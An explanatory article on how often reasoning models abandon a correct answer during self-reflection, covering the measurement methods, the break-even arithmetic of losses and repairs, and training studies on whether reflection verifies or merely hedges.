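# Correct-to-incorrect answer flips during self-reflection in reasoning models

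## What is a correct-to-incorrect flip?

A correct-to-incorrect flip occurs when a language model reaches the right answer to a question, keeps reasoning, and replaces that answer with a wrong one. The reverse change, from a wrong answer to the right one, is called a repair. Researchers study both in reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of reasoning before the final answer.

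Estimates of how often models abandon right answers vary considerably. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) ran a small reasoning model eight times on each of 367 mathematics problems. In 3.4% of the runs, the model had the right answer early on but finished with a wrong one. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) found rates from about 4% to about 23% in models that reason about images, depending on the model and the benchmark. The spread comes partly from differences in the models and questions, and partly from differences in what each study counts.

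### Reasoning models, traces and reflection

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a trace, and then gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are the best-known early examples. Hu, Gu and colleagues describe the usual training method in their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). The model first learns to imitate worked solutions, then trains by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. In its basic form, the reward in this second stage depends only on whether the final answer is right. A needless doubt in the middle of a trace therefore doesn't lower the reward if the model still answers correctly.

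Traces contain many phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. An invented trace might run:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Six numbers are multiples of both, so 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The answer is 47. Wait, those six numbers are in both lists, so I should take them out twice. 33 + 20 − 12 = 41. The answer is 41.

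The right answer is 47. Each of the six shared numbers is counted twice in the sum of 33 and 20, so subtracting six leaves each counted once, whereas subtracting twelve leaves them out of the count.

Everything after the first "The answer is 47" is reflection, the part of a trace that follows a first answer and rechecks, doubts or reworks it. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng et al., 2025) also marks the start of reflection at the first answer. Within reflection, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu et al., 2025) distinguishes between checking the work so far, considering what another choice would have led to, finding the cause of a mistake, and changing strategy. A hesitation word such as "wait", "but" or "alternatively" can introduce any of these, but it can also appear when the model does none of them.

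The 47 in the example is an intermediate answer, which is any answer the model holds before the end of a trace. It is also a written answer, because the model states it. Researchers can instead get a forced answer by stopping a trace partway through and making the model answer immediately.

### Four transitions, and the lost answer

Between the first answer and the final one, a right answer can stay right or become wrong, and a wrong answer can become right or stay wrong. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes these four cases for models told to revise their own work, and later papers use the same scheme under several names. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) uses "negative flips" and "positive flips", while *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses "corruption" and "correction". Kang and colleagues also split the wrong-to-wrong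 case by whether the model repeats its wrong answer or moves to a different wrong one.

Many traces contain more than two answers, so a flip may later be reversed. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of a trace. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, they found about three brief reversals per trace, in which the answer changed and then returned within a few sentences. They interpret these reversals as local instability rather than changes in the model's decision. That seems plausible, because when two options are almost equally likely, one sentence can change which is more likely and the next can change it back.

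A lost answer is a stricter notion, in which the trace had the correct answer at some point but ended with a wrong one. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) formally define this as "answer drift". A trace that commits to answers a₁, a₂, …, aₖ in that order drifts when aₖ is wrong and at least one earlier answer is right. Caldarella and colleagues apply the same idea to forced answers and call it harmful overthinking. They distinguish it from verbose overthinking, where the model keeps reasoning after reaching the right answer but still ends with it, so the extra text only wastes computation.

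With 47 as the right answer, the terms sort out as follows.

| Answers in order | Flips | First answer against final answer | Lost answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47, 47 | 0 | right stays right | no |
| 47, 41 | 1 | right to wrong | yes |
| 47, 41, 47 | 2 | right stays right | no |
| 41, 47 | 1 | wrong to right | no |
| 41, 47, 41 | 2 | wrong stays wrong | yes |
| 41, 53 | 0 | wrong stays wrong | no |

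If the correct answer is 47, a study that compares only first and final answers classifies the sequence 41, 47, 41 as "wrong stays wrong." It doesn't count the change from 47 back to 41. A study that counts every flip records a right-to-wrong change in 47, 41, 47, even though the user receives the right answer.

Studies also use different denominators for the flip rate. Caldarella and colleagues divide correct-to-incorrect flips by all questions. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, divides them by the answers that were right at first. Kang and colleagues divide by the number of steps from one written answer to the next, so every restatement of an unchanged answer enlarges the total. If a model is right at first on 80% of questions and changes 3% of those answers to wrong ones, the flip rate is 3% by Zhang's measure and 2.4% as a share of all questions. The rate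 is even lower as a share of steps if the model restates its answer several times in most traces.

A correct-to-incorrect flip also bears on honesty, since the model may report a wrong answer while its reasoning still supports the right one. A flip alone does not show that this happened. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) points out that a flip rate combines cases where the reasoning went wrong with cases where the reasoning stayed right but the reported answer did not.

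### How losses and repairs add up

Let p be the accuracy of first answers, b the share of right first answers that reflection breaks, and f the share of wrong first answers that it fixes. Then

final accuracy = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

The first term is the share of answers that stay right, and the second is the share of wrong answers that become right, both out of all questions. Subtracting p gives the net effect of reflection, (1 − p)f − pb. This is an identity, so it holds exactly for any set of questions with recorded answers from before and after reflection.

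If a model first answers p = 80% of questions correctly and reflection fixes f = 10% of its wrong answers, the fixes add 2 percentage points to accuracy. If reflection also breaks b = 2% of the right answers, that removes 1.6 points, for a net gain of 0.4. If b is 3%, it removes 2.4 points, for a net loss of 0.4. Gains and losses cancel when b = f(1 − p)/p, which is 2.5% here.

Breaking even is harder for a more accurate model because it has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. To break even, the share of wrong answers it fixes (f) must equal the share of right answers it breaks (b) multiplied by p/(1 − p), where p is its accuracy before reflection. Reitich calculates this multiplier as 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a model that breaks more than about 5% of its right answers becomes less accurate even if it fixes every wrong one.

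Zhang's counts on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school math problems, show the effect in real models. Each model answered, then revised its answer when told to. This is a second pass rather than reflection within a single trace, but the same arithmetic applies.

| Model | Right at first (p) | Right answers broken (b) | Wrong answers fixed (f) | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | +25.5 points |
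| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | +6.5 points |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 92.5% | 2.5% | 27.3% | −0.3 points |

Llama changed nearly a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones but still gained 25 points overall. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started with 1,220 right answers, changed 31 of them (about one in forty) to wrong ones and corrected 27 wrong answers, so it ended with four fewer right answers than it started with.

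Two of these rows need caution. Phi's deficit of four answers could easily be due to chance, and about half of its first traces hit a limit of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before finishing. Llama's starting accuracy looks suspiciously low, since Yang and colleagues recorded 71.0% on the same benchmark for the older Llama3-8B. Many of Llama's 381 repairs may have corrected the format of an answer rather than its mathematics. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) aims to avoid this confusion by measuring the two separately. The contrast between the two reasoning models in the table doesn't depend on Llama.

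The same pattern appears within a benchmark when questions differ in difficulty. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, self-correction by five models without a reasoning mode made 342 correct answers incorrect and fixed 233 incorrect ones. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and by 1.1% on hard ones, where the models had fewer correct answers to lose.

Accuracy before and after self-reflection is not enough to determine b and f. In an early result, GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 when asked to check itself. Reitich shows that this fits anything from 8 losses with no repairs to 17 losses with 9 repairs. Both b and f also depend on the particular questions and instructions, not only on the model.

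### Three tests of verification

Hu and colleagues report that some researchers think reflection keeps long reasoning from collapsing, while others think it is mostly superficial. Reflection might be verification, which is checking that responds to whether the answer is right or wrong. Or it might be learned hedging, which is doubt that the model expresses out of habit from training, whether or not anything is wrong. The two explanations predict different patterns across many traces, but a single trace rarely shows which is correct, since "wait" looks the same in both cases. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, quote a solution in which the model OLMo-3 used the word 36 times, including in "Wait, 2 is 2/1." That looks like habit, but the same model could still hesitate more often where it has made a mistake.

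Doubt should be more frequent after errors. To test this, Kou and colleagues copy a stretch of correct reasoning, insert one arithmetic error into the copy, and let the model continue both versions. They then record whether a hesitation word or similar marker appears within two sentences. The hit rate is the share of faulty versions followed by a marker, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct versions followed by one. Signal detection theory combines them into d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. If the model produces markers purely out of habit, the two rates are equal and d′ is zero.

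False alarms must be counted to distinguish better error detection from more frequent hesitation. For example, a model that hesitates after 60% of errors and 20% of clean steps would have a d′ of about 1.1. If further training raised those rates to 90% and 60%, the model would catch far more errors, but its d′ would be about 1.0. It would write "wait" more often without being any better at telling errors from clean steps.

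**When a model voices doubt, its answer or its confidence in that answer should change.** Checking this requires a measure that doesn't rely on the wording of the trace. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) uses forced answers and probes, which are small classifiers that predict the final answer from a model's internal activations. If a probe stays above 90% confidence in one option while the trace works through all the others, the deliberation is a performance, the "theater" of the title. A sound check of a correct answer ends with the same answer, so the change to look for is a dip in confidence followed by a recovery. A change doesn't prove that the check was sound, since the answer in the invented trace above moves from 47 to 41.

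**Repairs should outnumber losses.** In the notation of the formula, (1 − p)f should exceed pb. Reflection would only break even if it discarded the first answer and drew a fresh one with the same probability p of being right. It would then break a share 1 − p of the right answers and fix a share p of the wrong ones, so losses and repairs would each equal p(1 − p) of all questions. A surplus of repairs is therefore evidence that reflection does more than redraw the answer, although a second attempt might also do better simply because more work went into it.

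A model can pass the planted-error test and still break more answers than it fixes. *The Calibration Floor* expresses b as the product of two rates, how often the model starts a revision when its answer is right and how often such a revision breaks the answer. It splits f in the same way for wrong answers. If a revision is as likely to break a right answer as to fix a wrong one, then at 80% accuracy the model must start revisions more than four times as often on wrong answers as on right ones to gain accuracy. At 95% accuracy, it must start them more than nineteen times as often. Suppose the model that hesitates after 60% of errors and 20% of clean steps starts revisions on wrong and right answers at those same rates, and that one revision in ten changes the outcome. Then f is 6% and b is 2%, and at 80% accuracy the model loses 0.4 points, even though it hesitates three times as often after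 errors as after clean steps.

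## How can an answer be read from the middle of a trace?

To count lost answers, researchers first have to find out which answers the model reached during the trace. They have a second model extract the answers written in the trace, or they cut the trace at many points and force the model to answer at each one, or they ask a judge model whether the correct answer appeared in a trace that ended with a wrong one.

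In the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, an extractor would list the written answers, 47 and 41. Forcing an answer after the opening sentence, which contains only the counts 33 and 20, might produce their sum, so the forced answers could be 53, 47 and 41. A judge given the correct answer, 47, would report that it appeared. All three methods find the lost answer here, but their findings differ when the model never writes its early answer down or when a forced answer is only a guess.

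### Extracting written answers

An extractor needs a rule for what counts as an answer. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) accepts a sentence if it contains an answer value and the model could plausibly stop reasoning within the next couple of sentences. "Therefore, I think the answer is X" qualifies, but a sentence that asks whether X is correct does not, nor does a hedged guess such as "Maybe the answer is X." A language model applied this rule to traces from three models with 32 billion parameters each. Its precision averaged 0.89, meaning that the researchers' own labels agreed with about nine in ten of the sentences it marked as answers. Precision doesn't measure how many answers it missed. Human readers accepted 94% of the answers picked out by a similar extractor from Kang and colleagues.

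Extraction requires knowing what quantity the question asks for, but not solving the question. An extractor that solves it may report its own answer instead of the one in the trace. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* guards against this by showing the extracting model only the trace and the list of valid letters, without the question or the correct answer. The model can also return "N" if the trace reaches no clear conclusion. GPT-4o then repeated the extraction on 260 cases. Where the first model had found correct reasoning behind a wrong reported answer, GPT-4o chose the same letter 86% of the time, abstained 13% of the time and chose a different letter 1% of the time. This study extracted only the conclusion of each trace, but the same precautions would suit intermediate answers.

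Extraction misses any answer the model holds but hasn't written. Boppana and colleagues compared forced answers with the guesses of a second model, which read the trace so far and could reply "N/A". On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, forced answers matched DeepSeek-R1's final choice much earlier in the trace than the second model's guesses did. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, forced answers and guesses both started near chance and improved at about the same pace. Extraction therefore seems to miss answers most often on questions that a model can answer from memory.

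A trace must also contain at least two different written answers for an extractor to find that a correct answer was lost. Cheng and colleagues found that only 11% to 16% of traces did, depending on the model, so extraction could find a lost answer in at most that share of the same traces.

### Forcing an answer

In forced answering, the model first writes its whole trace without interruption. The researchers then copy the trace up to a chosen point and add a marker that closes the reasoning, followed by the opening words of an answer. The model completes the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The researchers repeat this for the next chosen point.

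Zhou and colleagues cut the trace every 512 tokens, add the words "Final Answer" with an empty box, and allow the model up to 48 tokens to fill it. Caldarella and colleagues cut the trace after every line and add a sentence beginning "Oh, I suddenly got the answer". Both methods miss a right answer that appears and disappears between two cuts, so cutting more often can reveal more right answers that the model later lost.

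The words added to a cut trace could change the answer. Zhou and colleagues checked this on cut traces where the model also answered without them, and the two answers were both right or both wrong in 85.7% of cases. They conclude that the wording matters little, which is reasonable for average accuracy because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. The result is less reassuring for lost answers, because they found these in only 3.4% of runs, while about one reading in seven changed between right and wrong with the wording.

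Agreement is much higher if the cut comes right after a written answer. When Kang and colleagues stopped traces at such points and let the model finish, it gave a different answer less than 0.5% of the time. They had selected traces that ended correctly and stated the correct answer more than six times, so these were easy cases.

Forcing can also miss an answer that the model has already worked out. In smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, Boppana and colleagues found that probes of the internal activations predicted the final answer more accurately as the trace went on, while forced answers hardly improved. They suggest that the forcing prompt may be too unlike the text these models normally produce.

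### Asking a judge about failed traces

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined wrong responses to hard mathematics and science questions. One language model split each response wherever the approach changed. Two reasoning models then read each piece along with the problem and the correct answer, and rated out of 2 how confident they were that the piece could lead to that answer. A piece counted as correct if either model gave it a 2. More than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one such piece.

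The judges decided whether an approach could have led to the right answer, so a promising start counts even if the model never got an answer from it. The result is therefore not a rate of lost answers. The judges also knew the correct answer, which makes it easier to see a solution in an unfinished argument.

The judges' mistakes also accumulate. On 90 test pieces, they recognized 82.9% of the correct ones and 81.8% of the incorrect ones, so they passed about 18% of the incorrect pieces. If these mistakes were independent, the judges would pass at least one piece in 63% of responses made of five incorrect pieces, and in 87% of those made of ten. Mistakes within the same response are probably correlated, which would lower these figures. Even so, judge error alone could account for a good part of the 70%.

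*ARBOR* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) uses a program to check whether each step is correct. A language model only translates the step into a formal statement, such as which person lives in which house, and the program checks that statement against the rules and the earlier steps. The translation was at least 89% accurate on every task. The method requires problems that a program can represent fully, and the paper tests it on logic puzzles, the arithmetic game 24 and planning tasks.

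A judge that reads only failed traces misses every trace in which the model kept a right answer. It also misses those in which reflection corrected a wrong answer, so it cannot show whether reflection does more good than harm.

### How forced answers flicker

Datta and colleagues tracked flicker, or brief reversals in forced answers, by forcing an answer before the first sentence of each trace and after every sentence. They tested four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the latter at two levels of reasoning effort. The tasks were 1,000 four-option questions, 500 mathematics questions with numerical answers, 1,000 questions that required a search query and 1,000 requests that required a choice of tool. On the multiple-choice and numerical questions, they recorded the most probable answer at each point, so random sampling of the forced answer can't explain the flicker there.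 Each reading differs from the previous one only by the added sentence.

Their measure counts a short-lived flip when the answer leaves a value for at most three sentences and then returns to it. The overall average of about three per trace combines multiple-choice questions, on which models averaged 1.0 to 2.3 short-lived flips per trace, with numerical questions, on which they averaged 3.4 to 5.8. On three harder tests, including GPQA-Diamond and the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, the averages were 6.5 to 7.1. When the model only had to choose a tool, the averages were below 0.5. The formula counts overlapping reversals separately, so the sequence C, B, C, B, C scores three even though the answer leaves C only twice.

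To remove the flicker, Datta and colleagues accept a new answer only after it has lasted for k sentences in a row. Until then, the previous answer stands. Suppose k is 3 and the forced answers are

> C, C, C, B, C, C, D, D, D, D

This smoothing removes the single B. It keeps the switch to D but records it at the ninth sentence, two sentences after D first appeared. For Qwen3-4B, it reduced the average number of answer changes from 3.6 to 0.6 on multiple-choice questions and from 7.2 to 1.6 on numerical ones.

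Smoothing also erases a right answer that lasted only one or two sentences. This leads to an undercount of lost answers if the definition requires only that the trace held the right answer at some point.

Datta and colleagues conclude that models decide early. They report that, averaged over all tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of cases and wrote another 760 tokens after the last change. These averages depend heavily on the mix of tasks. The table gives the Qwen3-4B results before smoothing.

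| Task | Answer changed at least once | Reasoning tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 2% | 41% |
| Writing a search query | 47% | 65% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 41% | 36% |
| Numerical questions | 81% | 43% |

On numerical questions, the answer given without any reasoning usually changed at least once before the end. On AIME 2026, only 16% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change, or 33% with smoothing. Answers settled early in tool choice, but not in competition mathematics. The counts include changes from one wrong answer to another, so they don't measure how often a correct answer was lost.

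### Right answers by chance

A forced answer can be right by luck. Suppose researchers cut each failed trace on a four-option question at five points, and the model makes an independent random guess each time. The chance that at least one guess is right is 1 − (3/4)⁵, or about 76%, so they would record about three quarters of the failures as lost answers, although every correct answer was a lucky guess. With ten cuts, they would record about 94%.

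However, forced answers from one trace depend on each other, because each cut contains all the text of the cuts before it. A conclusion that the model wrote early is still in its input at later cuts, and it strongly influences the answer. When Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B received only the last line of a trace in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), their accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of their accuracy with the full trace. Removing only that line lowered their accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters answered correctly 35% of the time when given correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer line, and 99% of the time when given corrupted reasoning and a correct answer line.

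This dependence can raise or lower the chance rate. If the model makes one guess and repeats it at all five cuts, the right option appears 25% of the time instead of 76%. If the trace instead discusses options A, B, C and D in turn, and each forced answer copies the option under discussion, the right option is certain to appear. Researchers therefore can't just subtract 76% from their results, and have to make chance hits rarer.

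Free-form questions rule out most lucky guesses. If the answer could be any of 1,000 whole numbers, five random guesses would include it about 0.5% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues looked at questions that models had solved at some point in the trace, and found that the models lost the right answer on 24% of the free-form questions and 11% of the multiple-choice ones. They argue that random fluctuation would produce at least as many losses on multiple-choice questions as on free-form ones. This is good evidence that blind guessing isn't the main cause, though the two formats contained different questions, which may not have been equally hard. Free-form questions also don't rule out luck when a model wavers between two plausible answers, one of which is right.

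Another remedy is to require confidence. In *STEP*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) record the probability of every option at each cut, which distinguishes an option that leads with 30% from one that leads with 99%. They used these probabilities to predict whether a response was correct. On MMLU, the general-knowledge test from which MMLU-Redux derives, the average probability of the chosen option ranked correct responses above wrong ones 75% of the time, compared with 71% for an earlier score built from yes-or-no readings. The model tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is not a reasoning model, but the technique carries over to lost answers. Researchers could count an answer as held only if its probability exceeds, say, 80%, though they would need questions with a fixed list of options.

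Repeated sampling works for free-form questions too. Zhou and colleagues took 12 cuts at which the forced answer was right but the run ended wrong, and sampled 16 immediate answers at each. The share of right answers ranged from 38% to 100% and averaged 80%. At seven of the cuts, at least 15 of the 16 answers were right, so those answers were stable. At two others, only 6 of 16 were right, and it is doubtful that the model had reached the answer.

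Zhou and colleagues also use a stricter label that requires the same right answer at two neighboring cuts. If the answers at five cuts were independent guesses on a four-option question, this would lower the chance of earning the label by luck from 76% to 20%. The real reduction is probably smaller, because neighboring cuts share most of their text and a lucky answer can easily repeat.

### How the denominator changes the rate

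Two studies can agree about every answer in every trace and still publish different rates. Suppose a model produces 1,000 traces, of which 700 end with the right answer and 300 end with a wrong one, and that in 30 of those 300 the model had the right answer at some point. The traces also contain 4,000 reflections, each running from one written answer to the next, as in the counts by Kang and colleagues. Assume that each of the 30 traces contains exactly one correct-to-incorrect flip and that the other traces contain none.

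| Lost answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All traces | 30 / 1,000 | 3% |
| Traces that ended wrong | 30 / 300 | 10% |
| Traces that ever held the right answer | 30 / 730 | 4.1% |
| Reflections | 30 / 4,000 | 0.75% |

The 730 in the third row is the sum of the 700 traces that ended with the right answer and the 30 that reached it but ended with a wrong one. The highest rate is more than thirteen times the lowest, although the model's behavior is the same in every row.

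Wang et al. and Li et al. report their figures as shares of failed responses. Caldarella et al. change the denominator within one study, from all questions to only those solved at some point, when they compare answer formats.

Converting a share of failures into a share of all traces requires knowing the model's accuracy. If a tenth of failures are lost answers, they make up 5% of all traces for a model with 50% accuracy, but only 0.5% for a model with 95% accuracy. In tests by Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 92.5% of the hardest MATH500 problems. If 70% of its failures contained a promising approach, those failures would make up only about 5% of its responses to those problems.

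## How often does rechecking change an answer the model has written down?

Reasoning models rarely change an answer once they have written it down. Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models with between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. Some had learned by reinforcement learning and others by imitating the traces of a stronger model. The traces covered five sets of mathematics problems, from the fairly easy MATH500 to the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025. More than 90% of reflections, counted from one written answer to the next, left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The remaining reflections swapped one wrong answer for another or turned a right answer into a wrong one.

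The 90% figure overstates how much real checking models do, because restatements count as confirmations. Even a question such as "So the answer is 5?" counts as an answer.

Kang and colleagues show the right-to-wrong share only in charts, but their accuracy figures limit how large it can be. Over all the traces, repairs (wrong-to-right flips) minus right-to-wrong flips equals the number of right final answers minus the number of right first answers. For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, that difference is about 113 answers, or about 0.8% of the roughly 13,700 reflections in its traces. If 2% of the model's reflections are repairs, about 1.2% are right-to-wrong flips, and if 1% are repairs, about 0.2% are.

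Qwen3-8B averages four reflections per trace, so a rate of 1.2% per reflection comes to nearly five right-to-wrong flips for every 100 traces. The model may reverse some of those flips later, so on these figures at most 5% of traces lose a correct written answer by the end. Some studies that force answers report higher rates, partly because they also count correct answers that the model never wrote down.

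### What reflection adds to accuracy

Overall, rechecking turns more incorrect answers into correct ones than the reverse. Averaged over the five benchmarks, all eight models were more accurate in their final answers than in their first ones, by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Accuracy rose in 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, stayed the same in two and fell in three. The largest fall was 2.1 points, or about seven traces out of 332. Reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens.

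Models also tend to recheck more on easier problems, where they make fewer mistakes. Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 6.9 answers per trace on MATH500, where 92% of its first answers were right, and 3.7 on AIME 2025, where 68% were. Five other models showed the same pattern, while two wrote slightly fewer answers on MATH500. On hard problems, models might check their work before they write any answer, and this count would not include those checks. But *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counted reflective steps anywhere in the trace, and all four of its models also had the highest share of these steps on MATH500.

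Kang and colleagues also measured how much reflection helped by stopping Qwen3-8B at its first written answer. A small classifier checked each sentence as the model produced it and ended the reasoning at the first one that seemed to contain an answer, after which the model gave its final response. Average accuracy fell by 3.8 points, from 84.7% to 80.9%, and the model used 29.9% fewer tokens. In another version, a second classifier checked only the question and let the model continue to its third written answer if the question seemed likely to benefit from reflection. Compared with full reasoning, this version lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and token use by 24.5%.

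The 3.8-point loss is close to the 3.5-point gain from reflection in complete traces, but the two figures differ much more on individual benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy of first answers | Accuracy of final answers | Points added by reflection | Points lost by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 1.2 | 3.0 |
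| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 5.2 | 3.0 |

On the AIME problems, stopping the model early lowered accuracy by more than reflection had raised it. The classifier probably misclassified some intermediate results as answers and stopped the model too soon. On Olympiad Bench and MATH500, stopping lowered accuracy by less than reflection had raised it, so the stopped model was more accurate than its first answers. The classifier may have missed some first answers, so the model continued to a later one. Some first answers may also have been right in substance, and the model only had to write them out properly to get credit.

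If so, some of the repairs in complete traces are changes of format. AIME answers are always whole numbers, so formatting errors are unlikely, while Olympiad Bench answers can be formulas or lists. Consistent with this explanation, Qwen3-8B's net gain equals two thirds of its wrong first answers on MATH500, compared with 9% on AIME 2025. But mistakes on easy problems may also be easier to fix, and the accuracy figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

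### What models do when they check an answer

Chen and colleagues examined the checks that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, made after answering mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, and all five corrections were to formatting. QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

Three correct answers becoming incorrect are too few to estimate how often this happens, and they don't contradict the net gains found by Kang and colleagues, who didn't test QwQ and used a later version of DeepSeek-R1. But the five formatting corrections show that a study can count several repairs even when the model found no mistakes in its mathematics.

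Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of real repairs to how these models check their work. They labeled more than 277,000 reasoning steps, mostly with a language model whose instructions they had tuned to match expert labels. When the models reflected, they mainly looked back over their work for errors, and seldom identified why an attempt had failed or changed their strategy as a result. Most checks after an answer largely repeated the earlier reasoning, so they were likely to repeat any mistake in it.

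In one of the rare exceptions, the coordinates in the code for a problem's diagram gave a triangle an area of 81, but the problem stated that one part of the triangle had an area of 288. The model wrote that the coordinates were only for drawing and started again without them. Because it had found the cause of the contradiction, it could avoid the same mistake on the next attempt.

The researchers then tested whether prompting could produce more corrections. In 62 cases where DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, they cut the trace just after that answer first appeared. They then added instructions and examples prompting the model to find the cause of the error, consider what another choice would have led to, and adjust its strategy. The models reached the right answer in 43 of the 62 cases (69%).

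This shows that the models could solve many of the problems they had failed to repair. It doesn't show that the prompt would raise accuracy in ordinary use, because the researchers tested it only on answers they knew to be wrong, so it couldn't turn any right answers into wrong ones. Suppose it fixed 69% of wrong answers for a model that is right 95% of the time. By the break-even formula, accuracy would still fall if the prompt also broke more than about 3.7% of the right answers. It could plausibly break that many, because it tells the model to look for the cause of an error even when there is none.

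The test also had no comparison group in which the models continued from the same point without the special instructions, so the models might have solved some of the 43 problems on any second attempt.

Newer models may check their answers better. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on MiniMax-M2. It answered 94% of the problems correctly, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-R1, and wrote about three times as many steps per trace. MiniMax-M2's traces were more likely to end with the right answer when they contained a larger share of self-checking, which wasn't true of the older models. Chen and colleagues describe this as more effective self-monitoring, but the same correlation would appear if MiniMax-M2 checked more on easy problems, as most of the models in the study by Kang and colleagues did.

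### Can training teach a model to repair its answers?

If models learn to recheck through training, different training might make rechecking more useful. Kang and colleagues tested this by training two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to imitate reasoning models' traces.

Their first experiment varied how much reflection the training traces contained. They made six versions of the data by cutting successful traces after the first written answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and letting the original model finish. Every version contained 28 million tokens, so the one with the most reflection covered about half as many problems as the one with the least.

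Training on traces with more reflection made models more accurate, mainly by improving their first answers. Training on Qwen3-8B traces cut at the sixth answer instead of the first raised final accuracy by 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later reflection for only 0.3, although the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per trace. With DeepSeek-R1 traces, the gain was 3.8 points, of which reflection contributed 1.15.

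Kang and colleagues suggest that traces with more reflection show several ways to solve the same problem, and that training on them helps a model get new problems right on its first attempt. That would explain why reflective training data is useful even when the reflection rarely fixes anything. But the experiment wasn't a strong test of whether training can teach a model to fix wrong answers, because it used only successful traces that kept returning to the right answer. The model would have seen few examples of a wrong answer being replaced.

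Their second experiment supplied those examples. For each of about 6,000 problems, they had one Qwen3-8B trace in which a wrong answer became right and another in which every written answer was right. They built five training sets, using the trace with a repair for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the problems. They then measured how often a right written answer followed a wrong one.

The examples of repair made no clear difference. Llama's repair rate was 5.0% after training without them and 5.3% after training on them alone. Qwen's rates were 4.1% and 3.6%, respectively. With mixtures in between, the rates went up and down without a trend, and final accuracy varied by no more than 1.7 points for either model. These repair rates are higher than the 2% given earlier partly because they exclude reflections that began with a correct answer.

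Imitation may be a poor way to teach a model to correct its mistakes, because a model that learns to copy a whole trace copies the mistake along with the correction. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it rewards the final result. Yet when Kang and colleagues compared two open models before and after reinforcement learning, the gain again came almost entirely from first answers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, first answers improved by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection by 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

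These results fit learned hedging better than verification, at least for small models trained by imitation. The models learned to write thousands of extra tokens of reflection without becoming much better at correcting their answers. The results don't rule out verification altogether, since a model may still catch some errors with an ability it had before this training.

### Why other studies count more useful reflections

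He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, found a much higher share of useful reflections. They collected 1,236 traces from DeepSeek-R1, an early version of QwQ and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. Annotators with master's or doctoral degrees judged each trace section by section. On average, they rated 67.8% of reflections as useless, leaving about 32% effective. The researchers give a range of 30% to 40% across models. The low end is fifteen times the 2% that Kang and colleagues report for repairs.

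Most of this gap comes from what each study counts. He and colleagues call a reflection effective if it leads to the right answer, whether or not it replaces a wrong answer the model has already written. Catching an algebra slip halfway through a solution, or giving up on a method that isn't working, can count even if the model hasn't written an answer yet. Kang and colleagues start counting only after the first answer.

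He and colleagues also used automatic checks to select traces that were likely to contain errors before the annotators began, so reflection had more to fix than it would in traces from a model that is right 90% of the time. The units also differ. He and colleagues divided each trace into sections, 16 on average, each covering a separate subtask, so one section could contain several restatements of an answer that Kang and colleagues would count separately.

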